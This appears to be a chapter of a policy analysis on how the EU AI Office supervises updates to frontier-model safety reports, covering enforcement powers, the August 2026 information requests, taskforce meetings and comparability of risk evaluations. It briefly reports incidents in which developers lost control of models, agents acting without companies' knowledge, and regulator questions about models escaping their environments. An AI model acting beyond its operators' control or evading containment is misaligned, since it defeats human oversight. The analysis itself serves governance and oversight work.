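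OpenAI's own timetable gave it another reason to review its Framework that summer. If it counts the Code's effective date as 2 August 2025, its first yearly assessment was due by 2 August 2026, 12 days after it acknowledged the attack. An assessment still under way in late July could have included lessons from the attack. If OpenAI had already finished in June and the attack gave it reasonable grounds to doubt its Framework, it would have needed a second assessment. Any material change to the public summary should then appear in a changelog within 30 days, so outsiders can check at least this part of the procedure.

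OpenAI continued to publish on related subjects in the autumn. Its safety news page lists a 29 October article on how the company detects misaligned models and a 9 November article on Control Room, a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Both subjects relate to the July failures, but the titles alone don't establish that the attack prompted the work or that OpenAI added either one to its Framework.

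OpenAI hasn't formally reported every incident. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had submitted no formal report on a later, recently discovered security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of the rules, but notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Even if no report was required, OpenAI still had to consider whether the incident undermined any of its Justifications. The Commission said it was assessing the safety improvements that AI developers had recently made.

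## How the AI Office supervises updates

The Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only under the AI Act. A signatory that sends the AI Office an updated Model Report late has therefore broken a commitment, but not necessarily the law. The consequences of a late, thin or missing update depend on whether the company has also breached its duties under Article 55 of the Act, especially the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

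Suppose a company adds a tool that materially undermines the Justification for its model. If it completed a sound risk assessment before the launch and only missed the five-day deadline for giving access to the report, an infringement of Article 55 would be hard to prove. If it launched the tool without any new assessment, it has probably infringed the article, whether or not it signed the Code. A thin update is harder to judge because, if the company claims in its report that the tool barely raises the cyber risk but gives no test results, the AI Office can't tell whether the company did poor work or described good work badly.

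### Requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines

The AI Office usually begins with informal requests to providers. On its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if they aren't enough. Until 2 August 2026, the Office had no formal powers over model providers and could only "engage informally" with them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

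Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a provider. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. If an update lacks detail, the AI Office could ask for the missing test results and the records behind the provider's conclusion. A signatory has already promised to supply many such records under Measure 10.1, but a formal request adds a legal risk because an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, even if the model turns out to be safe.

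If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The recitals to the AI Act (European Union, 2024) also allow independent experts to evaluate models on the Office's behalf. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company's biology score rose from 38% to 44% because its testers had found better prompts. If the company had never repeated the test, an evaluation by the AI Office could still have found the higher score. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it needn't rely solely on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise.

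Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the version of the article adopted in 2024, the Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A missing update alone therefore doesn't entitle the Commission to request new safeguards, but it gives the AI Office a good reason to evaluate the model.

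The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and the amount depends on its nature, gravity and duration, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Duration matters for updates because a company that has known for six months that its Justification no longer holds is in a worse position than one that found out last week. The Commission must also take into account commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

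### Companies that haven't signed

The same powers and fines apply to companies that haven't signed the Code, although the Code's deadlines don't bind them. If such a company gives its model a much larger compute budget eight months after its last risk assessment, it hasn't missed a deadline, but the AI Office can still ask how it knew that the risks remained acceptable. A company that can't answer will struggle to show that it complies with Article 55.

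The AI Office is likely to judge a non-signatory's answer partly by the Code's standards. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, the Code informs the Commission's assessment of non-signatories' alternative approaches. It would therefore help the company to explain why its method finds the same problems as the triggers in Measure 7.6.

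A signatory is in one respect easier to challenge than a non-signatory, because its Model Report lists the conditions under which its argument would fail, and the AI Office can hold it to them. A non-signatory may never have written such conditions down. The European Commission says signing brings less administrative work and more legal certainty, which is probably true for a company that keeps its commitments.

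### How a missing update comes to light

The AI Office can notice a missing update only if it learns that one was due, and the model's provider usually sees the evidence first. Under Article 89(2), businesses that build AI systems on the model can complain to the Commission if they think the provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened this route two days before enforcement began. For example, a business might notice that a model has started to carry out payments without asking for confirmation. Its complaint could give the AI Office enough facts to start an inquiry, though it wouldn't prove an infringement.

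The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company's employees are more likely than its business customers to know about a bad test result that managers have ignored. An employee could report that the company had grounds for an update and when it learned of them, whereas a customer can usually report only what it sees from outside.

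The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Its members include Samwald and Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

The AI Office also needs enough staff to follow up on the information it receives. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has counted about ten companies with the most advanced models. There would be about four safety staff per company if they had no other work, and each company may send several long reports a year. The AI Office will probably have to choose which updates to examine closely.

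### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to the briefing on Mondaq. Mätzler's date is more credible, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and so Mätzler saw the AI Office's supervision at first hand, and because 29 August was a Saturday. The briefing's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the AI Act that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, wrote on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

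On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Mondaq briefing gives more than thirty for the copyright group alone, probably confusing that group with the total. The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

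Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office's safety requests asked about security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. The AI Office also asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. Along with the questions, it sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation.

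Virkkunen has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside experts. The Code explicitly commits signatories to using them, with exceptions, for example for similarly safe models. A non-signatory that tested its models thoroughly with its own staff could therefore dispute her reading of the Act.

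The AI Office can tell from companies' answers to the reported questions whether they should have updated their Model Reports, though none of the questions is directly about whether they did. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its monitoring found a new type of cyber misuse in June. If by September the company still hasn't updated its Model Report's statement that no such misuse has occurred, the AI Office can ask why.

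The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Model providers risk a fine if they ignore a request, according to the briefing on Mondaq, although the title could suggest that a reply was optional. The briefing distinguishes simple requests, which a company needn't answer, from requests by formal decision for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not for model providers.

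#### What has followed

According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents after the summer's attacks, but it judged them insufficient. By 9 November, all the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The last question is the most relevant to updates. A company that replaced a safeguard after an incident probably had reason to doubt the old one, and any Model Report that relied on the old safeguard may have needed an update.

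Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her statement that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a serious weakness for any rule that starts the update period when the company becomes aware of an incident, because the period doesn't start if nobody at the company knows. The AI Office would then have to show that the company monitored its models too little, which may be harder than showing that it missed a deadline.

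Euronews described the Commission as investigating the two companies, but Virkkunen told journalists in November that the first steps are always information requests and that opening investigations is also possible. This suggests that the Commission hadn't yet opened a formal investigation. To impose a fine over the summer's attacks, the Commission would also have to overcome the objection that the Act exempts research and testing before release. A case about an update would be stronger, because the company would already have placed the model on the market.

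### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office can also explain what it expects before a dispute arises, and does so partly through the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help them apply the Code coherently. Forecasting was one of the subjects of the Taskforce's third meeting. Better forecasts would help with updates, because a company that expects a new ability in spring can schedule the tests for it in winter.

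At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to apply usage data to the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires. According to CADE, usage data can complement tests done before release. They are especially useful for detecting a material change in how people use a model. For example, they may show within days that hospitals have begun to rely on a model, which a company could miss even if it repeated its tests every week.

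The Code has required monitoring after release since July 2025, and CADE's summary says only that usage data can support such monitoring. The trade publication Digital-Magazin overstates what happened when it describes the session as a shift from one-off testing to continuous observation, with new requirements for companies.

#### Marginal-risk clauses

Participants at the July meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more dangerous model, or with weaker safeguards, because a competitor's model already poses the risk. CADE reports that the AI Office wants to limit these clauses to exceptional cases.

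Suppose a company removes the filter from a model that can help with serious cyberattacks, arguing that attackers gain nothing new because a competitor already sells an equally capable model without one. This argument has some logic if the competitor's model is cheap and easy to get, but it makes the company's Justification depend on someone else's product. If the competitor adds a filter a month later, the argument fails and the company has to update its Model Report. The company should therefore include this possibility among the report's failure conditions.

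Two companies could also cite each other's models to justify not restoring their safeguards, even though both could restore them. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause raises a similar problem.

According to Digital-Magazin, the AI Office demands strict proof and procedures from a company that relies on such a clause. The magazine adds that the company must name the competing model and document the tests it still performs. This would be sensible, but it seems to be the magazine's own interpretation.

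The AI Office published its report on the meeting on 3 August. The report can't amend the Act or the Code, and a company doesn't infringe Article 55 merely by departing from the report. But it records the views of the authority that decides whether to open a case. Under recital (i), signatories should also read the Code in accordance with the AI Office's guidance. It is unclear whether a meeting report counts as such guidance, but a signatory would need a good reason to ignore it.

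### Who approves an update

The Code lets each company decide who approves an update, even though the company's five business days to give the AI Office access start with that approval. The October 2026 European Commission report on Commitment 8 provides some guidance by describing four responsibilities that a company must assign and explain in its Framework: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

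A company could have the person responsible for a risk prepare the update, a separate risk team check it, and the body in charge of oversight approve it. The Code doesn't require this division, but with it, the person who wants to launch the product wouldn't make the final decision on the report, and the approving body's minutes would show when the five business days began.

Measure 8.2 also requires that the people with these responsibilities have staff, money, information and computing power. Someone who has to approve an update but can't order another test has little choice but to trust the draft.

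The Commission report turns its interpretation of Commitment 8 into recommendations and a checklist. It does not create new duties, so its influence depends on how convincing its reasoning is and on whether the AI Office follows it. It also does not answer the main questions about updates under other commitments, such as how long a "reasonable amount of time" is.

### Reports that are hard to compare

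The AI Office may learn less than it needs to know even from complete, punctual reports. GovAI argues that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and formats differ. One company might report that beginners complete 30% more laboratory steps with its model than with a search engine, while another might report a score of 62% on a written exam. The AI Office can't tell from these figures which model is more dangerous. It has the same problem with two versions of one model if the company changed its test in between.

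GovAI also criticises two gaps that matter after release. Companies mostly test the version they offer to ordinary customers and give less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, in which selected users get different access to a model. Regulators can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk.

The report makes nine recommendations in five priority areas:

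- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they resist misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

Linking thresholds to responses would be particularly useful for updates. If a company commits in its Framework to applying a specific filter once a model scores 50%, and an updated Model Report gives a score of 53%, the AI Office can check whether the filter is in place. If the company commits only to "enhanced safeguards", it can decide afterwards what that meant.

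Some of these recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. They are easier to apply to biological risks than to loss of control, where companies and researchers agree less on what to measure.

#### A taxonomy of judgement calls

A standard format wouldn't reveal every choice behind a result. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies often present value judgements as technical steps. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task.

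The way a company counts refusals can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if they are left out. If a risk tier begins at 55%, the model reaches it only when refusals count as successes. OpenAI uses this rule, which is the cautious one because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss it. But if a company changed the rule between two updates, the score could fall by 20 points even though the model had stayed the same.

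Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life that call for judgement. Companies would have to say what they decided at each step and on what principles. This would let the AI Office compare companies and identify and challenge consistent outliers, without prescribing the decisions themselves. She suggests including the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code and says a first version could draw on documents that are already public.

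A decision not to update a Model Report would be an obvious entry in the taxonomy. Companies have to explain an update in a changelog, but they don't have to notify the AI Office each time they judge a change immaterial. With the taxonomy, the AI Office might see that one company treats a 3-point gain on a cyber test as immaterial while another starts a new assessment after a 1-point gain.

Martino Lena says companies sign the Code to create a presumption of compliance, but the July 2026 amendment expressly rules out such a presumption. Her proposal doesn't depend on this point. A more serious problem is that companies could fill in every entry with stock phrases. The AI Office would then have more text to read without understanding the decisions any better, and its small safety staff would have to press companies for their real reasons.

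### The case for discretion

The strongest reason to leave companies some freedom is that test methods become outdated quickly. According to the European Commission, the Code's chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility as the technology develops when they presented the third draft in March 2025. If the final Code had prescribed particular tests in July 2025, companies might now have to run them instead of better ones. Martino Lena, despite her criticism, also calls it "overly optimistic" to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards.

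Proportionality is another reason. Recital (a) of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues allows less advanced methods where these are enough to rule out systemic risk conclusively. For example, a model that fails simple questions about laboratory work probably doesn't need a long trial with human participants after every update. Requiring such trials of every company would add cost without improving safety.

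Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry bodies also criticised the external risk assessments in the third draft as burdensome. They had an interest in lighter rules, but the work is considerable. If evaluation teams need 20 business days for each full round of tests, four updates a year take up 80 days, almost a third of the working year, that the same experts could otherwise spend developing better tests.

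These arguments justify freedom in choosing tests more than freedom in reporting the results. A company that has already decided how to count refusals needs only one sentence to state its rule.

A common test for all companies would be more controversial, because companies could train their models to do well on it and it would soon be out of date. It could still be useful alongside companies' own tests. Once the Commission's test environments are ready, the AI Office could run the same test on several companies' models and replace it when a better one appears. Companies would still be free to choose their own methods.
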